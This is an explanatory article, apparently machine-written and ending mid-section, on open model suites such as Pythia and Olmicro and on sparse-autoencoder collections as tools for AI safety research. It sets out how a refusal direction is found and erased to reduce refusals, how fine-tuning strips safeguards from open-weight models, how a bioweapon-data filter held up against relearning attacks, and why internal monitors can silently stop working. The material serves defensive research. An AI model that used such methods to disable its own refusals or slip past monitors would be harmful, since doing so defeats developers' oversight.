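# Open model suites and released interpretability tools as public goods for AI safety research

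## What has been released, and why do safety researchers need it?

Open model suites are sets of language models that an organisation publishes with records of their training, so that outsiders can study how the models learn and behave. Released interpretability tools are each made for a particular model or family of models, and help researchers interpret the numbers inside it. The best-known suite is Pythia, which the non-profit research group EleutherAI published in 2023. The best-known tools are the Gemma Scope collections from Google DeepMind. Both are free to download. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, use them because companies let few outsiders look inside the most capable models.

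### What is inside a model, and who can see it

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it does so. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, and after that they stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and a particular text while making a prediction, so they change with every text. The computation runs through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer before, so researchers can ask at which layer some piece of information appears.

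During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called training checkpoints. Training on a large amount of text produces a base model, which continues the text it is given and doesn't reliably answer questions. Further training on instructions and conversations turns it into a chat model, and models learn to refuse some requests mostly at this stage. Developers often publish both base and chat models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released its OLMo 2 models in a base and an instruction-following version at every size from 1 to 32 billion parameters, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026).

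How much of this an outsider can see depends on the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, and three of them matter most for research. With an API (application programming interface), a customer's program sends text to a model on the developer's computers and gets text back. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model (train it a little further on their own examples), but the weights stay with the developer. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, and usually its checkpoints.

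People often call any downloadable model "open source", which blurs the difference between the last two. Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama models come with code for running them but not for training them, and under a restrictive licence. Some models fall in between. Lambert (2026), who helped build Ai2's models, gives the example of NVIDIA's Nemotron in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard. NVIDIA publishes the model with much of its training data, but not all of it.

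### One task at three levels of access

Suppose a researcher wants to find where a chat model represents that a request is harmful. A developer could use that knowledge to watch for the signal while the model runs, but an attacker could also use it to try to switch the signal off.

With an API, a researcher can send a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones and count the refusals. This measures the model's behaviour, but unreliably. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that a commercial service may add filters and hidden instructions to the model, so a refusal may not come from the model itself. The developer may also change the model without notice. On one test, which asked whether a number was prime, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between the March and June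 2023 versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions have since been withdrawn, so nobody can repeat the comparison.

Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings, including why it gives a particular output. Its mechanistic branch works directly on the model's internals. Michaelov and colleagues judge closed models insufficient for mechanistic work, without qualification. That seems right for outsiders who can only send a model text and read the text it returns.

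With open weights the task becomes feasible, and the procedure is surprisingly simple. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, carried it out on chat versions of Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, using a method that Andy Arditi and colleagues had published in 2024. They ran harmful and harmless requests through the model and recorded the activations at every layer, at the positions just after the request. For each layer and position they averaged the activations over the harmful requests, averaged them over the harmless ones, and subtracted:

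direction = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Each result is a candidate direction, a pattern across the activations along which harmful and harmless requests differ. That difference might come from something other than harmfulness, such as longer requests or odder words, so the team tested each candidate by editing the activations. They erased it and checked whether the model still refused harmful requests, then added it and checked whether the model began to refuse harmless ones. They threw out candidates whose removal changed the model's answers to harmless requests too much, and candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where an edit may only suppress the words of a refusal. They kept the remaining candidate whose removal cut refusals most.

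A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs because a single unit in a model often responds to several unrelated things, whereas a latent in a well-trained SAE responds to one thing a person can name.

At their chosen layer, He and colleagues used an SAE to break down the activations on a sample refusal, then tested the latents that were active on at least five of the refusal's tokens (words or pieces of words). In the 4-billion-parameter model, adding one such latent raised refusals of unsafe requests on XSTest, a refusal benchmark, from 68.5% to 95%, but it also raised refusals of safe requests from 3.2% to 51.6%.

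The team wanted a latent that would make the model refuse any request, and they picked it by counting refusals. A latent chosen this way could represent something closer to "refuse now" than to "this request is harmful", and the jump in refusals of safe requests is consistent with that. When they added a random latent instead, refusals of unsafe requests fell to 2.3%, which suggests that an edit of this size disturbs the model whichever latent is used. Researchers need the model's weights to run the further experiments that would distinguish these explanations, because API access is not enough.

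Open weights also do not show how the direction got there. With a fully open model, the researcher can repeat the subtraction at successive checkpoints to see when the direction first appears. If the release records the order of the training data, as Pythia's does, the researcher can then read what the model was trained on just before that point. Those documents are only a possible cause, because many other things changed over the same stretch of training. To test them, the researcher can return to the earlier checkpoint, remove or alter the documents, resume training and check whether the direction still appears. Because this kind of work depends on data and code, Michaelov and colleagues answer only "sometimes" when they ask whether open weights suffice for mechanistic work.

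Even a fully open release may omit the training stage a researcher needs. Ai2's newest suite, Olmicro, contains only base models. According to *Olmicro* (Park, 2026), a summary for Korean users of the programming library PyTorch, Ai2 reported experiments with further training but did not include the resulting models or the code for that stage. A researcher could use Olmicro to study how a base model learns to distinguish harmful from harmless text, but would have to do the refusal training themselves. In *Olmo 3*, its November 2025 announcement of a larger family, Ai2 promises the "entire model flow" with traceability back to the training data, which makes that family better suited to studying refusal training.

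### Commercial models, research suites and tools

Many of the models that safety researchers use were released by Meta, Alibaba and other companies for commercial reasons, such as making a rival's product cheap and plentiful. Lambert lists Llama, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as open-weight models "used for research", separately from the fully open models. Findings about such models are more interesting because the models are capable and widely deployed, but they can be awkward to experiment on. Park repeats a complaint from Ai2's technical report that the small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models learned partly by imitating a larger "teacher" model. Comparing models of different sizes to study the effect of scale therefore also measures the effect of the teacher.

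Research suites are designed to avoid these problems. Their developers train models of several sizes with the same recipe and save the checkpoints, even if the models perform somewhat worse. Before Pythia, researchers who wanted such models often had to train them themselves. A Stanford group, for example, retrained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, ten times from different random starting points and published intermediate checkpoints for the small versions. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the suites then in use and found none that combined public models, public training data in a known order, and a consistent design across sizes.

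Model suites become outdated. Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models, and can process only 2,048 tokens at a time. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* gives both facts as reasons for a successor, and adds that researchers had asked for small open models they could study on modest hardware.

The interpretability artifacts Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope are collections of SAEs rather than language models, and each collection was trained on the activations of one existing model family. Google DeepMind and Alibaba made Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope for their own models, while academics who had no part in building Llama made Llama Scope. An SAE trained on one layer of one model generally will not work on another model, so choosing a collection also means choosing a model. The collections save researchers from training SAEs themselves,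 which He and colleagues describe as expensive enough to keep the supply of such collections small.

The table below lists the main releases in order. Lambert dates most of the models and sorts their licences into permissive and custom. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone use, change and resell a model if they keep the licence notice, while custom licences add conditions. Some conditions hardly affect a university laboratory, such as Moonshot AI's requirement for a separate agreement above a revenue threshold. Rules on acceptable use could matter more, since safety researchers often make a model misbehave on purpose, though Lambert notes that courts have yet to test much of this.

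| Date | Release | Developer | What was released | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | Weights of 4 models, 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters | — |
| Jul 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience, a research collaboration | Weights, data and code; 5 models, 560 million to 176 billion | Custom, with use restrictions |
| Apr 2023 | Pythia | EleutherAI | 16 models, 70 million to 12 billion; 154 checkpoints each; data and code | Apache 2.0 |
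| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta | Weights and code to run them | Custom, with an acceptable-use policy |
| 2024 | Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | SAEs for Gemma 2 | — |
| 2024 | Llama Scope | Fudan University | SAEs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 | — |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Weights | MIT |
| Apr 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | Weights | Apache 2.0 |
| Aug 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI | Weights of 2 models | Apache 2.0 |
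| Nov 2025 | Olmo 3 | Ai2 | Weights, data and code | — |
| Dec 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | SAEs and related tools for Gemma 3 | — |
| 2026 | Qwen-Scope | Alibaba | SAEs for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | — |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Weights | Custom, with a revenue threshold |
| Nov 2026 | Olmicro | Ai2 | 5 base models, 275 million to 2.7 billion; 1,707 checkpoints in all; data and code | Apache 2.0 |

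A dash marks a licence that none of the works named above gives.

### Is "need" the right word?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists safety research among the benefits of open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some research on interpretability and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) requires direct access to a model's parameters, which an API does not provide. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind that framework, publishes open-weight models and so has a stake in the claim, but the harmful-request example supports it.

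Only some safety research needs these releases. Plenty of it only tests how a model behaves, and much of that can be done through an API, with the weaknesses already described. Researchers employed by a closed developer can study its models from the inside without any public release. A group that lacked Pythia might have trained similar models itself, as the Stanford group did with GPT-2, but later and perhaps less well. So it is an open question how much safety research would not have been done, or would have come later or been worse, without these releases.

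Anyone can download a model suite for free without leaving less for others, so users have little reason to contribute to the next one. Somebody has to pay for the computers and the staff, and it is not obvious who will keep doing so, or why.

Free tools may also have steered the field towards certain models and methods. If one model family has good tools and another has none, it is natural for researchers to study the first, whether or not it is the better place to look for the danger they are worried about.

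## What can be learned from models released with their training checkpoints?

A researcher who has a model's checkpoints, training data and code can trace when a behaviour appeared and then test what caused it, as in the harmful-request example. EleutherAI designed Pythia for this kind of work, and most of the work described below uses Pythia or borrows from its design.

### How Pythia is built

EleutherAI trained 16 Pythia models, two at each of eight sizes. It trained one of each size on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a copy of the Pile without its near-duplicate documents. The eight models trained on each version processed the same text in the same order, so at any point in training they differ in size and in a few settings that developers normally adjust to size, but not in the text they have processed so far.

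Training runs in steps. At each step the model processes one batch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights a little. Biderman and colleagues used batches of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, and ran 143,000 steps. That fixes the total amount of text:

tokens per step = 1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152

tokens in total = 2,097,152 × 143,000 = 299,892,736,000, or about 300 billion

They saved the weights once before training (step 0), then after steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then after every 1,000th step:

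checkpoints per model = 1 + 10 + 143 = 154

The ten early checkpoints matter because models change quickly at the start of training. A researcher with only the checkpoints from steps 0 and 1,000 could not tell in what order the first changes happened.

The full Pile has 334 billion tokens, so the models in the first set never reached the last tenth of it. The copy without duplicates has 207 billion, so the models in the second set went through it about one and a half times. The second pass begins near step 98,700 (207 billion tokens divided by 2,097,152 tokens per step). Researchers can study what repetition does to a model by comparing checkpoints from just before and just after that step.

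The Pythia team preferred consistency to performance. For example, small models usually train on smaller batches than large ones, but all Pythia models use the same batch size. In the first version of the suite, three of the sizes had used batches twice as large as the others, and the two largest models had finished training on a different schedule from the rest. Biderman and colleagues retrained the whole suite to remove these differences, reran their experiments on the new models, and left the old ones online for anyone who had already used them. Putting consistency first seems to have hurt performance little, since the models performed about as well as other public models of similar size from the same period.

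### Tracing one passage through training

Because the order of the data is public, a researcher can work out when a model trained on a particular passage. Number the sequences from 1 in training order. Each step uses 1,024 of them, so:

step = sequence number ÷ 1,024, rounded up

Dividing 50,000,000 by 1,024, the number of sequences per step, gives 48,828.125, so the model trained on sequence 50,000,000 at step 48,829. The nearest checkpoints are step 48,000, before the model processed the sequence, and step 49,000, after it. EleutherAI also supplies a script that rebuilds the batches, so the researcher can check this by printing the text used at any step.

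To test whether the model memorised the sequence, the researcher gives each checkpoint the first 32 tokens and checks whether it produces the next 32 exactly. If the earlier checkpoint fails and the later one succeeds, the model probably memorised the sequence during the training between them. If both succeed, the earlier training data may have contained another copy, or the sequence may be easy to predict, like a list of consecutive numbers. If both fail, the model had not memorised the sequence by the later checkpoint, although training on another copy could still change that.

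The conclusion in the first case is only probable because the two checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Between them, the model trained on 1,024,000 sequences, any of which could have contained the same passage. Using the models trained without near-duplicates makes this less likely. A better test is to go back to step 48,000, replace the sequence with something else, and resume training to step 49,000. If the new model can no longer complete the passage, the sequence was the cause.

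### Memorisation and frequent facts

Biderman and colleagues ran the 32-token test on the opening of every sequence in the training data to find out whether a model is more likely to memorise text from late in training. Several of them expected this because they thought a model gradually absorbs older text into more general knowledge and has had less time to do so with recent text. If they were right, a developer could protect private information by putting it early in the training data.

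They turned out to be wrong. In the 12-billion-parameter models, memorised sequences came from all parts of training at roughly the same rate. The team counted the memorised sequences in successive groups of 512 and found that the counts very closely fit a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. This rules out a large trend but not a slight one. The team also admits that its choice of 32 tokens was largely arbitrary, because trying every reasonable length would have taken about as much computing as retraining the suite. It still advises developers to put sensitive text at the beginning of training. This won't prevent memorisation, but developers can detect the problem in a partly trained model instead of a finished one.

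A second study looked at whether models do better on questions involving terms that appear often in their training data. Earlier researchers had found such a link in finished models. Biderman and colleagues could count how often a term had appeared up to each checkpoint, which let them look for the point in training when the link begins. They gave the models addition and multiplication problems in which the first number ran from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50. For each first number, they compared a model's average accuracy across all the second numbers with how often the first number had appeared in the training data. They ran a similar test with trivia questions, counting how often the people, places and things in a question had appeared together with those in its answer.

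About 65,000 steps into training, or 45% of the way through, accuracy in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to correlate with how often the relevant terms appeared in the training data. This correlation was largely absent earlier in training and in smaller models. On multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most and least frequent tenths of numbers kept widening as training went on.

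The team calls the correlation an emergent property of larger models, but the smaller models' low accuracy could explain at least part of the pattern. Models below 1 billion parameters did badly on these tasks even with 16 worked examples in the prompt, and a model that gets nearly everything wrong can't do much better on frequent numbers than on rare ones. Frequent numbers may also be easier to work with. For example, 10 is common and simple to multiply by. Separating the effects of frequency and difficulty would take an experiment that changes only how often a number appears in the training data.

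### Changing the data and training again

The third study in the Pythia paper was an experiment of that sort, on gender bias. Biderman and colleagues took four models trained on the deduplicated data (70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) and went back to checkpoints from 21 billion tokens, or about 10,000 steps, before the end of training. They then repeated the rest of training on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. This changed the last 7% of training. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried changing the last 21%.

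They measured bias in two ways. In their adapted version of WinoBias, the model is given a sentence with two occupations and must choose which pronoun could stand for one of them. A score of 1 means the model always picks the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. CrowS-Pairs measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two versions of a sentence.

Scores on WinoBias fell for every model the team retrained, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell, most clearly in the larger models. The retrained models predicted the last word of a passage almost as well as before, so the intervention had not simply damaged them. Because the team changed only the pronouns, that change must have caused the difference between each retrained model and its original, which a comparison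 of two models trained on different datasets could not have shown.

It is less clear that the models became less biased in any useful sense. If half the occupations in a test are stereotypically female, a model that always answered "her" would score 0.5, the same as an unbiased model. Training on text without masculine pronouns could easily push a model toward answering "her" more often, although this alone would not take the largest model below 0.5.

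*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applies the same logic to a whole training run, and is one of the most direct contributions of this kind of work to AI safety. It examines whether a developer can keep a model from learning about biological weapons by removing the relevant documents from its training data. Developers usually add safeguards at the end of training, but anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and attackers had been able to undo those safeguards within a few hundred steps of further training. Attackers should find it harder to extract knowledge that the model never learned.

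The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained new models with the architecture of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on 550 billion tokens of newer data. To filter the data, they first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of words associated with the topic, which made up 8.42% of documents in the main training data. The strictest version of the filter removed all flagged documents. In other versions, a small language model trained on expert-labelled examples reviewed them and restored those it judged harmless. Even with this review, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

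The standard test, WMDP-Bio, has four possible answers to each question, and the team found that always choosing the longest one gives 46% correct. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version of the test in which the model cannot compare the options. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version. On general knowledge and common sense, they did as well as the model trained on unfiltered data.

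O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the forbidden topics. The filtered models resisted relearning much better than models with safeguards added after training. The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions at first, but it quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models.

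The filtered models could still easily use the answer when the team put a passage containing it into the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The fine-tuning attack ran for only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. An attacker with more time and data could go further, so the result is best taken as a large increase in the effort an attack requires. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm.

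The team also tried, unsuccessfully, to confuse the model further by having another model rewrite papers on the topic to contain false information and mixing these into the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the model's scores on the test.

The filtered and unfiltered models and the data are public, so other researchers can compare models whose training differed in a known way. For example, they can test methods meant to remove knowledge from a trained model by comparing the results with models that lacked that knowledge from the start.

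### Would a second training run give the same result?

All the original Pythia findings rest on one training run per model. In each run, a number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the order in which the documents are shuffled. If a different seed would have given a different result, the finding doesn't hold for models of that size in general.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, set out to measure how much this matters. They took five small sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and trained each again with nine new seeds. Together with the original runs this makes 50, and the 45 new ones add 45 × 154 = 6,930 checkpoints. Since the program shuffles documents before it cuts them into sequences, a sequence from one run generally does not exist in another. Anyone who wants to trace a passage has to use the data files for the right seed,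 which the team also released.

Training followed much the same course in all but two of the 50 runs. Models began to answer better than chance at around step 1,000 and improved most between then and step 100,000. In the two exceptions, both at 410 million parameters, the prediction error suddenly jumped and accuracy fell well below that of the other eight runs at that size.

Individual answers were much less stable. The team measured how well models trained with different seeds agreed on the same multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the end of training, agreement was only about 0.5 on the two tests they show in most detail. So two runs can have nearly the same accuracy and still get different questions right. Researchers can be more confident when studying average scores across a suite than when explaining why one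 model gave a particular answer.

Gender bias scores also varied a lot between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this reflects flaws in the tests, which can be small and contain poor questions, more than real differences between the models. Biderman and colleagues had used one of these tests, CrowS-Pairs, in the pronoun experiment and had wondered whether the fluctuations in its scores were real. The WinoBias result is therefore the stronger part of that experiment, though neither group repeated the pronoun swap with a new seed.

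The team also looked for early signs of the two failed runs. They tracked simple statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread, and used them to sort the checkpoints into five states. The failed runs moved through these states in an unusual order long before their accuracy dropped. The method can't yet serve as an early warning, because it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably, and by then most of the money has been spent. The evidence also comes from only ten runs, all at the one model size where any run failed.

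PolyPythias stops at 410 million parameters because larger models would have cost too much to train ten times, so it doesn't show whether larger models are as stable.

### Following a mechanism through training

The studies so far mostly look at the text a model takes in and the answers it gives. Checkpoints also let researchers examine the model's internals at each stage of training and follow a mechanism as it forms. The standard example is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which studied circuits in Pythia models. A circuit is the smallest set of a model's components, and connections between them, that is enough to do a particular task.

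One of the four tasks was to complete the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the circuit, the team estimated how much each connection inside the model mattered to the answer, then kept the most important ones until they had recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. They tested the circuit by replacing all activations outside it with activations from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still outputs "Mary", the circuit is enough to produce the right answer.

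The most important parts of this circuit were attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Pythia, they solve the problem in roughly three steps. Some heads detect that John appears twice. Others use this to direct attention away from John. The last group, called name-mover heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits at all 154 checkpoints in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens (roughly steps 1,000 to 3,800), regardless of model size. The models became able to do the task at the same time or just after. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster, and on this task the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned more slowly than the medium-sized ones.

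Afterwards, the method stayed the same, but the parts of the model that carried it out changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started to work as a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which found the next item in a series (Friday after Thursday, for instance), lost that function near the end of training just as a head in a later layer took it over. Performance on the tasks hardly changed. The team also measured how much of the model's success depended on each of the three steps, and the figures stayed fairly steady through training, generally above 50% and above 70% for the last step.

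This matters for monitoring a model's internals because developers often continue to train a model after they release it. A monitor that tracks one head could stop working after further training without any visible change in the model's behaviour, so it would need retesting after each update. A monitor aimed at the method as a whole might last longer.

The evidence covers tasks easy enough for even small models to learn. The team traced the three-step method through training only for the John-and-Mary task, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more than one solution, so models could switch between them. They also used only Pythia, in part because no other suite offered so many checkpoints at so many sizes.

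### What Pythia lacks, and what newer suites add

Pythia's weaknesses now limit what researchers can study with it. Besides the low exam scores and short inputs already mentioned, Park's summary, *Olmicro*, reports that the largest model solves fewer than 5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Pythia models were also trained in only one stage, whereas developers now usually add a shorter stage on selected high-quality text and another that teaches the model to handle long inputs. They had no chat training either. Pythia is still good for studying memorisation or simple grammar, but researchers can't use it to study how a model learns to refuse a request, to reason through a problem in writing, or to mislead a user over a long conversation.

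Ai2 has released two families that deal with different parts of this problem.

| | Pythia | Olmo 3 | Olmicro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | April 2023 | November 2025 | November 2026 |
| Sizes | 8, from 70 million to 12 billion | 2: 7 billion and 32 billion | 5, from 275 million to 2.7 billion |
| Longest input | 2,048 tokens | About 65,000 tokens | About 65,000 tokens |
| Stages of base training | 1 | 3 | 3 |
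| Checkpoints | 154 per model, including 10 in the first 512 steps | From every stage | 1,707 in total, every 1,000 or 5,000 steps |
| Chat or reasoning models | No | Yes | No |
| Repeated runs | 10 per size for five small sizes, with PolyPythias | None announced | None announced |

Olmo 3 supplies the missing later stages of training. Ai2 trained chat models and "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, from the same base models. It also released versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Researchers can use these versions to study the effects of reinforcement learning by itself. The checkpoints also cover a long training history. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* used checkpoints from all three stages of base training, the first of which runs to step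 1,413,814.

There is also good evidence that the release is complete. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained the 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, using different software and Google's chips. Their model matched the original on data that neither had trained on. Ai2 staff took part, and the work covered only the first two of the three base stages, but few language models have passed a test like this.

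Olmo 3 lacks small models. Its two sizes are too few to show how something changes with scale, and according to Park's summary, even a 7-billion-parameter model is expensive for experiments that repeat the main stage of training. The later stages can be expensive too. When Ai2 extended the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter thinking model in December 2025, the extra training alone took 21 days on 224 chips. Most university groups can study such a model but can't retrain it with something changed, and that kind of retraining is what made the pronoun and filtering experiments convincing.

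Olmicro goes back to small models for this reason. According to Ai2, the main training stage of the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips. A group with one such machine could train that model ten times with different seeds in less than two weeks. The largest takes about a week on 16 machines. The Olmicro models are also much better than Pythia. Even the smallest scores well above chance on multiple-choice questions and can solve some mathematics and coding problems. The four smaller models' scores follow such a regular trend that Ai2 could predict the largest model's average score on Ai2's own set of tests to within 0.3 points.

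The suite makes it easier to experiment on one stage at a time. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights. Ai2 lowered it to zero at the end of every stage and carried only the weights into the next. A researcher can therefore start the second stage from any main-stage checkpoint, for example to test whether a certain kind of text has more effect if it comes early. Ai2 also released the training program's internal state, which records its recent adjustments, so that researchers can continue a run exactly as it was.

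Olmicro is a less controlled experiment than Pythia in one respect, because its models did not all train on the same amount of text, as Pythia's did. Ai2 gave each Olmicro model about 2,000 tokens per parameter in the main stage, so the smallest trained on 423 billion tokens and the largest on 5.07 trillion, twelve times as many. If the largest model can do something the smallest can't, the cause may be its size or the extra text. Comparing them after equal amounts of text does not fully solve this, because they are then at different points in their learning-rate schedules, unlike two Pythia models at the same step. At 423 billion tokens, the smallest Olmicro model has finished the stage and its learning rate has dropped to zero, while the largest has done a twelfth of the stage and its weights are still changing quickly.

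Olmicro also lacks Pythia's closely spaced early checkpoints, because Ai2 saved the models at most once every 1,000 steps. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models in PolyPythias began to learn which pronoun agrees with which noun. To study a change that early in Olmicro, researchers would have to rerun the beginning of training, which should take little compute for the smaller models.

Olmicro's new architecture is a harder obstacle to repeating the research done on Pythia. Pythia is a standard transformer, in which every layer has attention heads that can look back at each earlier token. Olmicro is a hybrid in which four out of five layers are recurrent and instead keep a running summary of fixed size. *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (Ai2, 2026), which presents the larger model that Olmicro builds on, explains that attention is good at recalling exact details, while recurrent layers are efficient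 at keeping track of things that change. Several recent commercial models, including Qwen3.5, also mix the two, so Olmicro is closer to current practice. But the circuit work on Pythia was largely about attention heads, and the smallest Olmicro model has only two layers that contain them. To repeat that work on Olmicro, researchers will first need comparable ways to trace what the recurrent layers do.

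## What is in a released sparse-autoencoder collection, and what did it cost?

Checkpoints let researchers follow a model's activations through training, but researchers still need a way to tell what the activations represent, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A small group can train one or two SAEs itself, but it needs hundreds to study how a model's layers work together, which a released collection supplies.

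### From an activation vector to a few latents

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activation vector. In Gemma 2 9B, Google's 9-billion-parameter model, the list has 3,584 numbers. Many researchers think that models fit far more than 3,584 concepts into such a list by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. An SAE is an attempt to recover these directions, so it needs many more latents than the activation vector has numbers. The SAEs for Gemma 2 9B each have between 16,384 and about a million latents, of which perhaps 50 are active on a typical token.

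An SAE consists of an encoder, which works out how active each latent is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector from the active latents. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define them as follows:

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, f is the list of latent activities, and x̂ is the reconstruction. W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The two b terms are learned offsets. The function σ decides which latents count as active. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which gives every latent its own learned threshold θ:

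JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and thresholds to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The squared error grows as the reconstruction gets worse, and the penalty grows with the number of active latents. The number λ sets how much extra error is worth having one fewer active latent. Training normally improves a network by following the slope of its loss, but a count of active latents has no slope to follow because it jumps between whole numbers. The team therefore used an approximate slope to train the thresholds.

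### A worked example

As a small example, consider an activation vector with only two numbers, x = (4.2, 2.9), and an SAE with four latents. For simplicity, the example assumes that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder and that the offsets are zero. (Gemma Scope's encoders start training as copies of their decoders, but can then change.) A latent's score is the sum of the activation numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the latent's direction. For the third latent, whose direction is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.6 × 2.9 = 5.1.

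| Latent responds to | Direction | Score | Threshold | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Legal text | (0, 1) | 2.9 | 3.5 | 0 |
| French legal text | (0.8, 0.6) | 5.1 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Computer code | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

Only the third latent passes its threshold, so the decoder uses it alone:

x̂ = 5.1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.08, 3.06)

squared error = (4.2 − 4.08)² + (2.9 − 3.06)² = 0.0144 + 0.0256 = 0.04

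With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.04 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.14. Another SAE might have lower thresholds for "French" and "legal text" and represent the same vector with those two latents, at activities 4.2 and 2.9. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the loss would be 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so training favours the single combined latent. With λ = 0.01, the losses are 0.05 and 0.02, so training favours the pair.

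So the latents a researcher finds depend partly on the choice of λ, which is a good reason for a collection to include several SAEs for the same place in a model. Lieberum and colleagues also think it plausible that the penalty leads wide SAEs to learn common combinations, like "French legal text", at the expense of new concepts.

The names in the table are invented. Training a real SAE produces only unnamed directions, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one responds to. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the usual shortcut, which is to collect the texts on which a latent is most active and ask a strong language model to summarise what they have in common.

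### How much the reconstruction loses

Researchers commonly measure an SAE's fidelity in two ways. Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares its errors with those of a very crude guess:

FVU = mean squared error of the SAE ÷ mean squared error of always guessing the average activation

If the average activation in the example were (2.2, 1.4), using it as the estimate of x would give a squared error of 2.0² + 1.5² = 6.25. The FVU for this one vector would then be 0.04 ÷ 6.25 = 0.0064, or 0.64%. A real measurement averages over many tokens. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 − FVU.

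The other measure, added language-model loss, is how much worse the model's predictions get when a researcher replaces its activations at one place with the SAE's reconstruction and lets the later layers run as usual. The loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the reconstruction lowers p from 50% to 40%, the loss rises from 0.693 to 0.916, so the added loss is 0.223. Lieberum and colleagues averaged the added loss over 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each.

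An SAE can have a low FVU but a high added loss, because the small part it misses may matter a lot to later layers. The reverse can also happen. Both measures help compare SAEs, but neither tests whether the latents correspond to concepts a person would recognise.

### What Gemma Scope contains

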